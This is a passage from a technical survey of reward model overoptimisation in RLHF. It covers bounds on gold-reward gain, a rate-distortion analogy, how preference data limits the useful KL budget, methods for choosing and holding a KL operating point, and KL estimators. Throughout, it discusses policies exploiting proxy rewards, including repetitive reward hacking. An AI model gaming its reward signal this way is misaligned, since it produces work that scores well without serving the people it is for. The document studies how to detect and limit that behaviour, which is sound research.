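gold gain ≤ σ√(2K) − δ KL(π_g‖π₀).

This looks like the fitted law α√K − βK, and Mroueh presents it as an explanation of the measured dip. But the result's last term uses the KL divergence of the policy tilted towards gold reward, not of the policy the developer trained. The result also assumes that overestimation grows at least in proportion to that divergence, which is close to assuming the decline.

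In the quality and length example, the first inequality is true but far too loose. It allows 2.85 at τ = 0.5, where gold reward peaks with a gain of 1.0, and 5.2 at τ = 0.25, where the gain has disappeared. π_g keeps responses close to the usual length, so they hardly show the error that the proxy-tilted policy exploits.

The second result covers best-of-n when the proxy is never wrong by more than ε. It limits the gold gain to

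σ√(2K) + 2ε(n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1))),

with K calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n. The factor in brackets bounds the total variation distance between best-of-n and the reference policy, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. It is 0.25 for n = 2, 0.78 for n = 16 and 0.99 for n = 1,000.

The proof also shows that gold gain can't trail proxy gain by more than the second term, so gold lags by at most 2ε, however large n becomes. The same reasoning applies to any two policies. If gold reward falls by 1 between two checkpoints while proxy reward holds steady or rises, the proxy must be wrong by at least 0.5 on some responses.

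A well-calibrated proxy would prevent the decline in gold reward. In their theoretical analysis, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy equal to the expected gold reward given the preference data. For any policy learned from those data, mean gold reward then equals mean proxy reward when averaged over the datasets that might have arisen, so raising one raises the other. Overoptimisation can occur in this setting only if the reward model departs from that ideal, whether through limited capacity, imperfect training or wrong assumptions.

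### Compressing noisy data

Rate–distortion theory has a closely related problem, in which a compressor receives a noisy signal but the user wants the clean one. Error against the noisy signal corresponds to the proxy, and error against the clean signal corresponds to gold reward. As the rate rises, the reconstruction gets closer to the noisy signal but may move away from the clean one. The classifier whose accuracy peaked while reconstruction quality kept improving showed a similar pattern.

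A designer who knows how the noise arises can avoid the decline. *Nonasymptotic noisy lossy source coding* (2014) credits Dobrushin and Tsybakov with showing that, at least for long sequences, the noisy problem becomes an ordinary one under a different distortion measure, the average distortion against the clean source given the noisy observation. Its counterpart here is m(r), the average gold reward given the proxy score. A compressor that minimises the new measure never loses accuracy as the rate rises, and tilting by m(r) instead of r would likewise never lower gold reward. In the quality and length example, gold gain would then approach 1.2, the most achievable from the proxy score alone.

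Other methods compress the noisy data directly and stop at the right level. *The Performance of Compression-Based Denoisers* (Song, Özgür and Weissman, 2025) traces this idea to several earlier works, including Natarajan's Occam filters, which set the allowed distortion equal to the strength of the noise. The compressor then has enough rate to encode the regular structure but not the noise. *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* reports an experiment on a corrupted Oscar Wilde quotation, in which the version picked out as structure was also the best reconstruction.

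A Gaussian example shows the fall and rise exactly. A signal has two independent components with variances 9 and 0, so the second is always zero. Adding noise of variance 1 to each gives observed variances of 10 and 1. The best compressor for the noisy data allows a squared error of θ in each component and sends nothing about a component whose variance is θ or less.

The error against the clean signal is 1 + 0.8θ for the first component. For the second, it is 0 when θ is at least 1 and 1 − θ when θ is less than 1.

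| θ | Rate (nats) | Clean error, first component | Clean error, second component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0 | No limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Total clean error falls from 9 to a minimum of 1.8 when θ equals the noise variance, then rises towards 2.0. It rises because the compressor begins to encode a component that contains only noise. Encoding a component reduces clean error only if its signal variance exceeds its noise variance. With the first component alone, clean error would keep falling to 1.0.

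The value 1.8 agrees with a general result by Song and colleagues. With a suitable distortion measure set at the noise level, a good compressor's output behaves like an independent draw from the distribution of clean signals given the noisy observation. Its squared error is therefore twice the lowest possible error, which is 0.9 here. The rate at this point equals the mutual information between the clean and noisy signals, 1.15 nats in the example. A compressor designed for clean error would have a slightly lower error of 1.71 at the same rate.

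Choosing the right distortion level for denoising is easier than choosing a KL budget for reward optimisation. The designer of a denoiser often knows the strength of the noise, while a developer has no comparable noise level for a reward model. Even so, *Rate-Distortion via Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2008) says the main difficulty in using its compressor for denoising is choosing the parameter that produces the desired distortion.

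The rise and fall also have different causes in the two problems. With squared error and an optimised code, the first small amount of rate allocated to a component reduces its error by twice its variance per nat. This initial reduction is 20 per nat for the first component and 2 for the second. All the rate therefore goes to the first component until its reduction falls to 2 per nat, at θ = 1. Components start receiving rate one at a time, in order of decreasing variance, and in this example the noise comes last.

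Expected reward behaves differently because the reference policy's responses already vary in every direction. The first movement in each direction uses almost no KL, so from the start the best policy moves in every direction the proxy rewards. In the quality and length example, length accounts for one fifth of K at every value of τ.

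## How preference data limits the useful KL budget

A developer may not know how noisy a reward model is, but does know M, the number of preference comparisons used to train it. Aouad and colleagues prove that M limits the gold reward any policy can gain, however large its KL budget. The limit depends on the logarithm of M, so the useful KL budget grows very slowly as M increases.

### A ceiling set by the data

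The model starts with a large collection of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent Gaussian variables with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and a policy may choose only relevant responses. Annotators compare M pairs, and the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the rewards or on the prompt. The reference policy is reward-blind, so its mean gold reward is μ. For any policy that learns from the comparisons,

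gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K half is the ceiling for Gaussian rewards derived earlier. The data half has a similar proof.

M pairs contain at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Let Z be the highest value of gold reward minus μ among the relevant responses that annotators compared, or zero if none is above μ. The gain can't exceed the mean of Z. For any λ > 0, exp(λZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(λ(gold − μ)) over those responses. There are at most 2pM of them on average, and each term has mean exp(λ²σ²/2), so

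E[exp(λZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pM exp(λ²σ²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pM) exp(λ²σ²/2).

The logarithm of the left-hand side is at least λ times the mean of Z. Therefore

gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/λ + λσ²/2,

and the best choice of λ gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The proof would hold even if the policy knew the exact gold reward of every compared response, so the ceiling is the same for noisy and exact labels.

### A dataset that attains the same order

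Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset to show that the ceiling has roughly the right form. It compares every pair among k = √(2M) responses, rounded down, which takes at most M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. The reference policy picks at random among the ranked responses that are relevant to the prompt. The optimised policy draws up to exp(K) of these and returns the highest-ranked one. Returning the best of s responses instead of a random one uses at most log s nats and, for large s, gains about σ√(2 log s).

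With noisy labels, the policy ranks each response by the share of comparisons it won. Each response is in k − 1 comparisons, so the noise averages out as k grows.

The table compares the ceiling with this construction for M = 300,000 and an unlimited KL budget. Gains are in standard deviations.

| p | Data limit, log(1 + 2pM) | Ceiling on gain | Relevant ranked responses | KL used (nats) | Gain |
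|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 5.2 | 774 | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 4.7 | about 77 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 8.7 | 4.2 | about 8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The paper describes the upper and lower bounds as within a factor of √2 of each other, but the ratio only approaches √2 as M goes to infinity with p fixed. At 300,000 comparisons, the upper bound is 1.6 times the lower bound for p = 1 and about three times the lower bound for p = 0.01.

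### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M in the best-of-n experiment described earlier, using Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, sampled 600 responses to each, and paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each M, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold gain. They fitted a + b f(M) to these gains at ten values of M, trying four functions f. As a check, they repeated the analysis with exponential tilting.

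The table shows R², the share of variation each fit explains, for four of the ten settings. In the noisy runs, about a third of the labels differed from the exact ones.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
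| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, they barely distinguish √log M from log M, and log M fits slightly better with noisy labels. The two are hard to tell apart because √log M is almost a straight line in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, deviating by at most about 4% of its total rise. The two larger proxies separate them better. With exact labels, paired tests favoured √log M over log M for both proxies, under best-of-n and under tilting.

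Under either form, returns to more data diminish steeply. Using 500 times more data raises √log M from 2.53 to 3.55, a factor of 1.4. Raising it by another factor of 1.4 would take about 60 billion comparisons. The measured gain can grow by a different factor because the fit includes a free constant a.

The numbers of prompts and proxy updates also grew with M, from two prompts and one update for the smallest dataset to 1,000 prompts and 500 updates for the largest. An earlier test by Gao and colleagues suggests that extra updates alone don't explain the improvement. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one lowered the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 and did not change the gold score. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. Greater prompt variety could still explain the improvement.

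The experiment also departs from a more basic assumption of the model, that rewards are independent. Under that assumption, a proxy can't generalise from one response to another, so responses that annotators haven't compared offer no gain. The evaluation prompts were new and annotators had compared none of their responses, but the real proxies still produced gains because they do generalise. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylised measure of how far prompts share responses, so a "response" in the model is better read as a kind of response that recurs across prompts. On that reading, the experiment supports the shape of the law but doesn't test its derivation.

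### Does the model explain the square-root law?

Aouad and colleagues write that their bounds explain the √K scaling law "precisely", but the bounds don't show that an ordinary reward model must follow that law. For budgets below the data limit, the model gives a ceiling proportional to √K and an example that reaches the same order. The ceiling is the general one again, and the example needs a specially designed dataset and reference policy.

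Real gold rewards also depart from the Gaussian assumption, with skewness ranging from −0.75 to −0.22 on the four prompts the team examined. Under the small-budget expansion, a skewness of −0.75 lowers the attainable gain at 1 nat from 1.41 to about 1.16 standard deviations.

The model doesn't produce the decline in gold reward because its proxy is the well-calibrated one described earlier, so proxy and gold reward rise together. Past the data limit, the gain levels off, and the extra budget is useless but not harmful. The paper warns that a budget growing faster than log(pM) risks overoptimisation, which is reasonable advice for real proxies but doesn't follow from the theorem.

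A simple example shows how a miscalibrated proxy can produce the decline. Suppose the data reveal the exact gold reward of half the reference policy's responses and nothing about the other half. In both halves gold reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A calibrated proxy scores every unknown response at 0. A faulty one gives them random scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Exponential tilting then gives:

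| K (nats) | Proxy gain, faulty proxy | Gold gain, faulty proxy | Gold gain, calibrated proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 2.12 | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| 1.9 | 3.45 | 0.18 | 1.69 |
| 4.9 | 5.85 | 0.05 | 2.92 |

Both proxies contain the same information about gold reward. The faulty proxy gives its highest scores mostly to unknown responses, so gold reward peaks at a KL of 0.8 nats and then falls almost to zero. With the calibrated proxy, gold reward keeps rising as KL increases, though with a finite dataset it would level off at the reward of the best known response.

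### How fast the budget should grow

Setting the two halves of the ceiling equal implies that the budget K should grow like log(pM). It is hard to measure p for a real dataset, but once pM is large, ten times more data adds log 10 = 2.3 nats whatever p is. The constructed dataset uses about log(p√(2M)) nats, so ten times more data adds only 1.15 nats.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) allows for errors in the proxy, starting from the reward model's root-mean-square error ε on the reference policy's responses. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error of its responses is at most nε², and their mean error is at most ε√n. The paper proves that losses of roughly this size occur for some reward models. When these losses are balanced against the benefit of more samples, the best n grows roughly as ε^(−2/3). If ε² falls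 in proportion to 1/M, a common rate in statistics but an assumption here, then n grows as the cube root of M and K as ⅓ log M.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, apply the earlier chi-squared bound on the proxy's mean error, √(1 + χ²) times ε, but their χ² also counts any difference between the training prompts and the prompts in use. They derive no rule for the number of labels, M, but their bound constrains any such rule. Because 1 + χ² is never smaller than exp(K), where K is the KL divergence (*Beyond exponential tilting*, 2026), the error bound is at least ε exp(K/2). If ε² falls as 1/M, the bound can stay constant only if K grows no faster than log M.

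| Argument | Growth of K with M | Nats added by ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Data ceiling (Aouad and colleagues) | log M | 2.3 |
| All-pairs dataset (Aouad and colleagues) | ½ log M | 1.15 |
| Best-of-n with error ε (Huang and colleagues) | ⅓ log M | 0.8 |
| Chi-squared bound (Tang and colleagues) | At most log M | At most 2.3 |

The same logarithm appears in importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that about exp(K) samples are necessary and sufficient in a fairly general setting, where K is the KL divergence between the two distributions. With 300,000 scored responses from the reference policy, a developer could therefore estimate the mean reward of policies up to about 12.6 nats away.

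So the logarithm is well supported, but its coefficient is uncertain by a factor of three. The experiment can't determine the coefficient because its fits describe the height of the gold peak, not the K at which it occurs. These limits also assume that a policy uses its KL efficiently. Reinforcement learning runs that end beyond 100 nats far exceed them, though much of their KL may go into changes that don't affect reward.

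### When there is too little data

The ceiling rises smoothly from M = 0, but real reward models seem to need a minimum amount of data. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them barely increased the gold reward. Above that threshold, more data helped every model, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need much less data to reach the threshold, although the team notes that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

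This is consistent with the theorem, which only gives an upper bound on what a learner can achieve, but it makes the logarithmic law a poor guide for small datasets. The fitted coefficients α and β also varied less regularly with data size than with model size, so the older experiments provide no formula in M to compare with the new one.

Reward models trained on human comparisons improve slowly with more data above the threshold. When Stiennon and colleagues increased their dataset from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, each doubling raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8 points.

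### When the starting point is better than average

In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a badly informed policy can lose little reward, because the reference policy's responses are no better than any others. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a similar selection problem without this feature. Their agent knows its environment and maximises a proxy reward with no KL limit. An agent that acts without any knowledge earns a fairly high true reward because it lacks the competence to cause much harm, while one that skilfully pursues an unrelated goal earns a low one. They call an outcome catastrophic if the average true reward falls below a threshold v between these two levels.

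If rewards are independent across outcomes, they prove that avoiding catastrophe requires the proxy to carry at least

(1/a) × KL(Bernoulli(v)‖Bernoulli(u))

nats of information about the true reward. Here u is slightly above the average reward from pursuing an unrelated goal, and a is the highest average probability with which a capable agent can bring about any one outcome. A small a raises the requirement because most safe outcomes will be out of reach in a given environment, so the proxy must identify many alternatives.

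With v = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the KL term is 1.6 nats, or 2.3 bits. If a = 10⁻⁶, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison label carries at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons, nearly eight times the largest dataset in the experiment above.

The size of this requirement depends heavily on generalisation. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal rewards, where *a* becomes the chance of reaching a group. They argue that *a* would stay tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together. But if the groups are so broad that an agent can nearly always reach any of them, *a* is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits.

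A language model's reference policy is more like the harmless starting point described by Marklund and colleagues than a reward-blind one. Training on demonstrations makes its ordinary responses much better than arbitrary text, and optimising a proxy that misses this can make the policy worse than it was at the start. A KL limit preserves some of that initial quality. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any positive amount of information, some proxy and some strength of KL regularisation improve on the best uninformed policy, provided that such policies sometimes differ in true reward. This result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", gives no formula for the useful strength.

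### Collecting comparisons during training

Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy as the agent acts, so that the designer can give feedback on new behaviour and the agent can query outcomes it is unsure of. The theorem of Aouad and colleagues doesn't cover this, because it assumes the compared pairs are fixed in advance. Choosing each pair in light of earlier answers could make a large difference. With exact labels and 300,000 comparisons, a sorting algorithm that does this can rank more than 20,000 responses, while comparing all pairs ranks only 774. The useful budget for p = 1 would rise from 6.7 to about 9.9 nats.

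Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested a simpler form of updating. In each of four training rounds, they collected 1,000 new comparisons of the latest responses from a 410-million-parameter policy. Overoptimisation generally shrank from round to round, but some remained after the fourth, and most methods improved little after the third. Training each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives, such as using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample from every round.

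Pooling raised M from 1,000 to 4,000, which increased √log M by only 10%, yet Wolf and colleagues describe the improvement in gold reward as dramatic. One possible reason is that the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons seen in the older experiments lies between these two dataset sizes. Another is that the new comparisons covered the responses the policy had begun to produce, where a reward model trained only on the first round's data is least reliable.

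## Choosing and holding an operating point

The operating point is the K at which a developer stops optimising, or the KL coefficient τ that produces that K. A developer can choose it in at least six ways, which differ mainly in how much the developer must know about gold reward.

### Pricing a nat

On the reward–KL frontier, τ is the proxy reward gained per extra nat. For Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ,

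τ = σ/√(2K).

With σ = 1, reward rises at a rate of 1.0 per nat at K = 0.5, 0.5 at K = 2 and 0.25 at K = 8. A whole extra nat adds somewhat less, because the rate falls as K grows. A developer who knows how much harm a nat of change does, in units of reward, can stop when the next nat would add less reward than that.

Leaving the reference policy is sometimes harmful in itself. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a positive or descriptive style. Labellers judged the style, and the team relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. But it is hard to say how much incoherence each extra nat of KL causes, and the amount probably changes as K grows.

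The KL coefficient is also measured in proxy reward per nat. In the quality and length example, proxy reward is still rising by 0.5 per nat where gold reward peaks.

### Reading the reward as a log-likelihood

If exp(r) is proportional to the probability that a response is acceptable, Bayes' rule fixes τ at 1, so τ does not need tuning. The tilted policy is then the posterior described by Korbak and colleagues.

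In reward models trained on comparisons, exp(r₁ − r₂) is usually the odds that response 1 beats response 2. The probability of beating a fixed opponent levels off near 1 as r grows, while exp(r) keeps growing. Against an opponent with a reward of 0, raising a response's reward from 2 to 4 raises its chance of winning from 88% to 98%, but multiplies exp(r) by 7.4. Conditioning on several independent wins would favour high rewards more strongly, but the data don't determine how many wins to require. Developers also often rescale rewards. Ziegler and colleagues set the variance to 1, which discards the original log-odds units.

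A perfect answer checker does define a likelihood, but it leads to a different τ. The log-likelihood is 0 for a correct answer and minus infinity for a wrong one, so the posterior is the reference policy restricted to correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that with rewards of 1 and 0, the KL-penalised optimum approaches this posterior as τ goes to zero. If the reference policy is right 10% of the time, the posterior's KL divergence from it is log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. Setting τ = 1 would raise accuracy only to 23%, because it treats a wrong answer as 37% as likely to be acceptable as a right one.

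### Fitting the gold curve

A developer can measure gold reward at several values of K, fit a curve and stop at its peak. This method targets the right quantity, and the developer does not need to locate the peak precisely because the fitted curves are flat near it.

The same flatness means that finding the peak takes many scored responses. Suppose gold scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the mean scores of two checkpoints differ by 0.05. Measuring that difference with a standard error of 0.025 takes about 3,200 scored responses per checkpoint, although using the same prompts for both reduces the number.

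Picking the best of several noisy measurements overstates the gain, as when the analyst in Russo and Zou's example reports the largest estimate. Evaluating the selected option again avoids this. *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, tests a checkpoint every 100 steps and keeps the one with the highest score on the Terminal-Bench Lite benchmark. It also reports that checkpoint's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which was not used to choose it.

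### Predicting the curve from reference samples

For best-of-n and exact tilting, the gold curve depends only on m, the average gold reward at each proxy score. A developer can therefore score one set of reference responses with both rewards and calculate the whole curve without training anything. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, converts proxy scores to ranks q between 0 and 1 and looks for the n at which

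∫₀¹ m(q) (1 + n log q) qⁿ⁻¹ dq = 0.

The left-hand side is the derivative of mean gold reward with respect to n. Suppose that m(q) = q − ½q²⁰, so that gold reward rises with rank until the top 11% of responses and then falls. Mean gold reward under best-of-n is then

n/(n + 1) − n/(2(n + 20)).

The gold curve is at 0.48 for a single sample, peaks at 0.75 near n = 8 (1.2 nats) and falls to 0.57 at n = 100. Because a gold curve can turn more than once, it is safer to calculate the whole curve than to stop at the first root.

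Khalaf and colleagues also tried this with trained proxies. They trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with 25% label noise, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The tuned n recovered the peak when gold reward rose and then fell as n increased. If optimising the proxy lowered gold reward from the start, the best choice was the reference policy.

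This approach needs at least on the order of exp(K) samples per prompt. Ziegler and colleagues used the same kind of reweighting to estimate the best proxy reward at each K, but this was impractical at larger values. A K of 10 nats requires about 22,000 responses per prompt, and the 112 nats that Wang and colleagues' runs reached or passed would require about 10⁴⁸. Gold labels are scarcer than responses, so it makes sense to score every response with the proxy and gold-label a larger share of the top-ranked ones. The prediction also doesn't carry over to a trained network, which can change the mix of responses at each proxy score.

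### Scaling the budget with the data

The arguments about preference data suggest that K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with a coefficient between ⅓ and 1. This gives only the change in K, so the developer needs a measured peak to start from. If best-of-n peaked at 4 nats with 30,000 comparisons, then 300,000 comparisons would move the peak to somewhere between 4.8 and 6.3 nats. The uncertainty matters little here because, under the fitted best-of-n form, stopping at one end of that range when the true peak is at the other loses about 2% of the peak gain.

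The extrapolation assumes that the reward model, the prompts and the optimiser stay the same. It also fails for datasets of fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, where reward models barely beat chance. In reinforcement learning, an unknown share of K comes from changes that affect neither reward, so the increase in measured K could be much larger.

### Stopping at the size of the proxy's error

A compressor used for denoising stops when its distortion equals the noise level. The literal counterpart in reward optimisation would be to stop when a policy's responses differ in proxy score by no more than the proxy's typical error. With Gaussian rewards, tilting never narrows the spread of scores, so this condition may never be met.

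A more useful version compares the proxy gain with the worst error that could accompany it. Let ε be the standard deviation of the proxy's error under the reference policy. For Gaussian rewards and exact tilting, the chi-squared divergence is exp(2K) − 1, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

gold gain ≥ σ√(2K) − ε√(exp(2K) − 1).

The right-hand side is largest at about 0.5 nats when ε is σ/2, 1.7 nats when ε is σ/10, and 3.6 nats when ε is σ/100. Estimating ε requires gold labels only for ordinary reference responses, but a small sample can miss rare, large errors.

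The guarantee is very conservative. In the quality and length example, ε is 1.5 and σ is 1.12, so the bound is negative at every positive K. A developer who followed it would not optimise at all, and would miss a gold gain of 1.0.

### The six choices on one example

The table applies each approach to the quality and length example with exact tilting.

| Approach | What the developer must know | K chosen (nats) | Gold gain |
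|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a nat, set at 0.25 | Cost of a nat | 10 | 0 |
| Reward as log-likelihood, τ = 1 | That the reward is calibrated | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Fitted gold curve | Gold reward at several K | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| Reweighted reference samples | Gold reward at each proxy score | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| Growth with log of data | A peak from another dataset | Depends on that peak | Depends on that peak |
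| Worst-case proxy error | Size of the error, ε | 0 | 0 |

A developer can't locate the peak from proxy scores and K alone. In this example, a change in the length people prefer can move or remove the peak without changing the proxy or anything the developer could plot from it.

### Holding K during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same τ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different values of K. They therefore let a controller adjust τ during some runs. At each update it calculates the relative error

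e = (K − K_target)/K_target,

clips e to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplies τ by 1 + 0.1e. If K is above the target, τ rises and pulls the policy back. If K is below it, τ falls. When K settles at the target, τ stops changing, and for an optimal policy it then equals the slope of the frontier there. The team used targets of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for positive text.

Clipping limits the change in τ to 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates and raising it tenfold takes at least 116. If τ starts far too low, the policy has time to overshoot the KL target. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) shows a PPO run of this kind, with an initial τ of 0.05. Its reward began to fall partway through training because the policy had moved so far that the penalty outweighed the reward.

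A target-rate loss, like the one Alemi and colleagues used for their autoencoder, is another option. The developer maximises

mean proxy reward − c|K − K₀|,

where K₀ is the chosen budget. On the frontier, an extra nat earns τ(K), which falls as K grows. If c is larger than τ(K₀), moving past K₀ loses more than it earns, so the optimum is exactly K₀. With Gaussian rewards, σ = 1 and K₀ = 2, any c above 0.5 gives the same answer. If c is too small, the policy overshoots to the K at which τ(K) = c.

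Early stopping needs no penalty, because the developer ends the run when K reaches the budget. Without a penalty, K grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so running 10% too long overshoots the budget by about 21%. A cruder version applies the budget after training. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched over initial coefficients and discarded every run that ended above a KL of 20, because larger values had tended to come with repetitive reward hacking.

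With best-of-n, choosing n sets K directly. A K of two nats takes about 19 samples, and four nats takes about 147. Each further nat multiplies the number of samples by roughly 2.7.

One can also move the operating point after training. Because the tilted policy is proportional to π₀ exp(r/τ), raising the ratio π/π₀ to a power λ and multiplying by π₀ gives the tilted policy for τ/λ. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies an earlier version of this result token by token, combining the outputs of the trained and reference models. The combination is only an estimate of the new optimum, but it adds almost no computation in DPO, which already runs both models. The method uses this estimate to choose a separate KL coefficient for each training pair.

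### Why a budget survives a change of scale

For Gaussian rewards, a fixed τ leads to

K = σ²/(2τ²).

With τ = 0.5, a reward model with σ = 1 gives a KL divergence of 2 nats. Doubling every score raises the divergence to 8 nats if τ stays fixed, whereas a budget of 2 nats still gives the same policy, with τ doubled to 1. This matters whenever a developer retrains the reward model, because its scale can shift.

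Normalising the scores helps but doesn't solve the problem. Ziegler and colleagues' reward had a variance of 1 over all prompts and responses together. If half of that variance is between prompts, the policy can act on only the other half, and K at a given τ is half as large.

GRPO often divides each reward by the standard deviation among the responses to the same prompt. For Gaussian rewards, this makes σ equal to 1 on every prompt, so a fixed τ gives every prompt the same K, 1/(2τ²). Best-of-n with a fixed n also divides the budget equally among prompts. Prompts whose responses hardly differ in reward then use as many nats as prompts with a lot to gain. *Tmax* only subtracts the mean, so the spread of rewards still differs between prompts.

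A KL budget has its own weaknesses, because the same K can produce much less progress with an inefficient optimiser and isn't comparable between responses of different lengths.

### Measuring K

K is the sum of the KL divergences at each token, averaged over the contexts that the policy itself produces. Training software may display the sum or the average per token, and the two can show different trends. Ziegler and colleagues' continuations had 24 tokens, so 10 nats was 0.42 nats per token. A limit on the per-token average lets K grow with length, and a policy can lower that average by adding filler that the reference policy would also have written.

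The gradients also differ. An early token changes the context for every later token, so the gradient of K must include its effect on later KL. Penalising each token's own KL ignores that effect. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) therefore distinguishes the two objectives and studies the whole-response version.

Three estimators are common. For a response sampled from the policy, let ℓ = log(π/π₀). Then

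k₁ = ℓ, k₂ = ℓ²/2 and k₃ = exp(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ.

The average of exp(−ℓ) under the policy is 1 as long as the policy gives some probability to everything the reference can produce, so k₃, like k₁, averages to K. The table shows both for the first tilted policy in the three-response example, where K is 0.173 nats.

| Estimator | Mean | Standard deviation | Can be negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0.173 | 0.57 | Yes |
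| k₂ | 0.180 | 0.10 | No |
| k₃ | 0.173 | 0.11 | No |

The advantage of k₂ and k₃ disappears when the two policies are far apart. With Gaussian rewards and K = 10, ℓ has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4.5 over whole responses. The mean of k₂ is 60. The mean of k₃ is still 10 in theory, but nearly all of the exp(−ℓ) term comes from responses too rare to appear in most samples, so the measured value is usually about 9. k₁ is the safer choice for whole responses, with a standard error of 0.14 nats from a thousand responses. k₂ and k₃ are better suited to single tokens, where the ratio usually stays close to 1.

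A good estimate of K can be a bad training loss. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that k₁, used directly as a loss, has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy. Subtracting k₁ from the reward, as PPO implementations usually do, gives the correct gradient, and so does using k₂ as a loss. These results assume that the responses come from the current policy.

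GRPO usually uses k₃ as a loss, which replaces log(π/π₀) with 1 − π₀/π in the gradient. The two are nearly equal only when the policies are close. For a response that has become 100 times more likely than under the reference, the correct coefficient is 4.6, but the k₃ loss gives 0.99. For one that has become 100 times less likely, the coefficients are −4.6 and −99. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the k₃ gradient is the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. The optimum is then no longer an exponential tilt, and τ no longer equals the extra reward gained per extra nat of K.

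Several papers propose repairs:

- *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k₃ by the ratio of the current policy's probability to that of the older policy that generated the token. This makes the gradient unbiased.
- *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k₃ with the gradient of k₂.
- *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) calculates the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens and samples only the remainder.

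*A Comedy of Estimators* cautions that for long responses, correcting the whole-response gradient for an outdated sampling policy produces very high variance.

Even an accurate average doesn't show how KL varies across prompts. A K of 2 nats could mean 2 nats on every prompt, or 0.1 nats on nine prompts out of ten and 19.1 on the tenth. An uneven split may be efficient, since the best policy uses more KL where rewards vary more, but the policy may also be exploiting the reward on one kind of prompt. Reporting the highest per-prompt values alongside the mean would show which prompts to inspect.

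### Tuning and hedging at inference time

Methods that select among sampled responses can change the operating point without retraining. Best-of-n can do this only in steps, such as from 0.19 nats with two samples to 0.43 with three. Khalaf and colleagues' Best-of-Poisson removes the steps by drawing a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, which can take any positive value, then adding one and running best-of-n with the result. When the method replaces proxy scores with ranks, its K is within 0.007 nats of that of the exponentially tilted policy with the same mean rank. That policy is tilted by rank, so it differs from one tilted by raw scores.

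Huang and colleagues, in their paper on best-of-n, separate the amount of computation from the strength of optimisation. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, approximates a policy with a chi-squared penalty. It samples N responses and gives each one the weight

max(0, (r − t)/τ),

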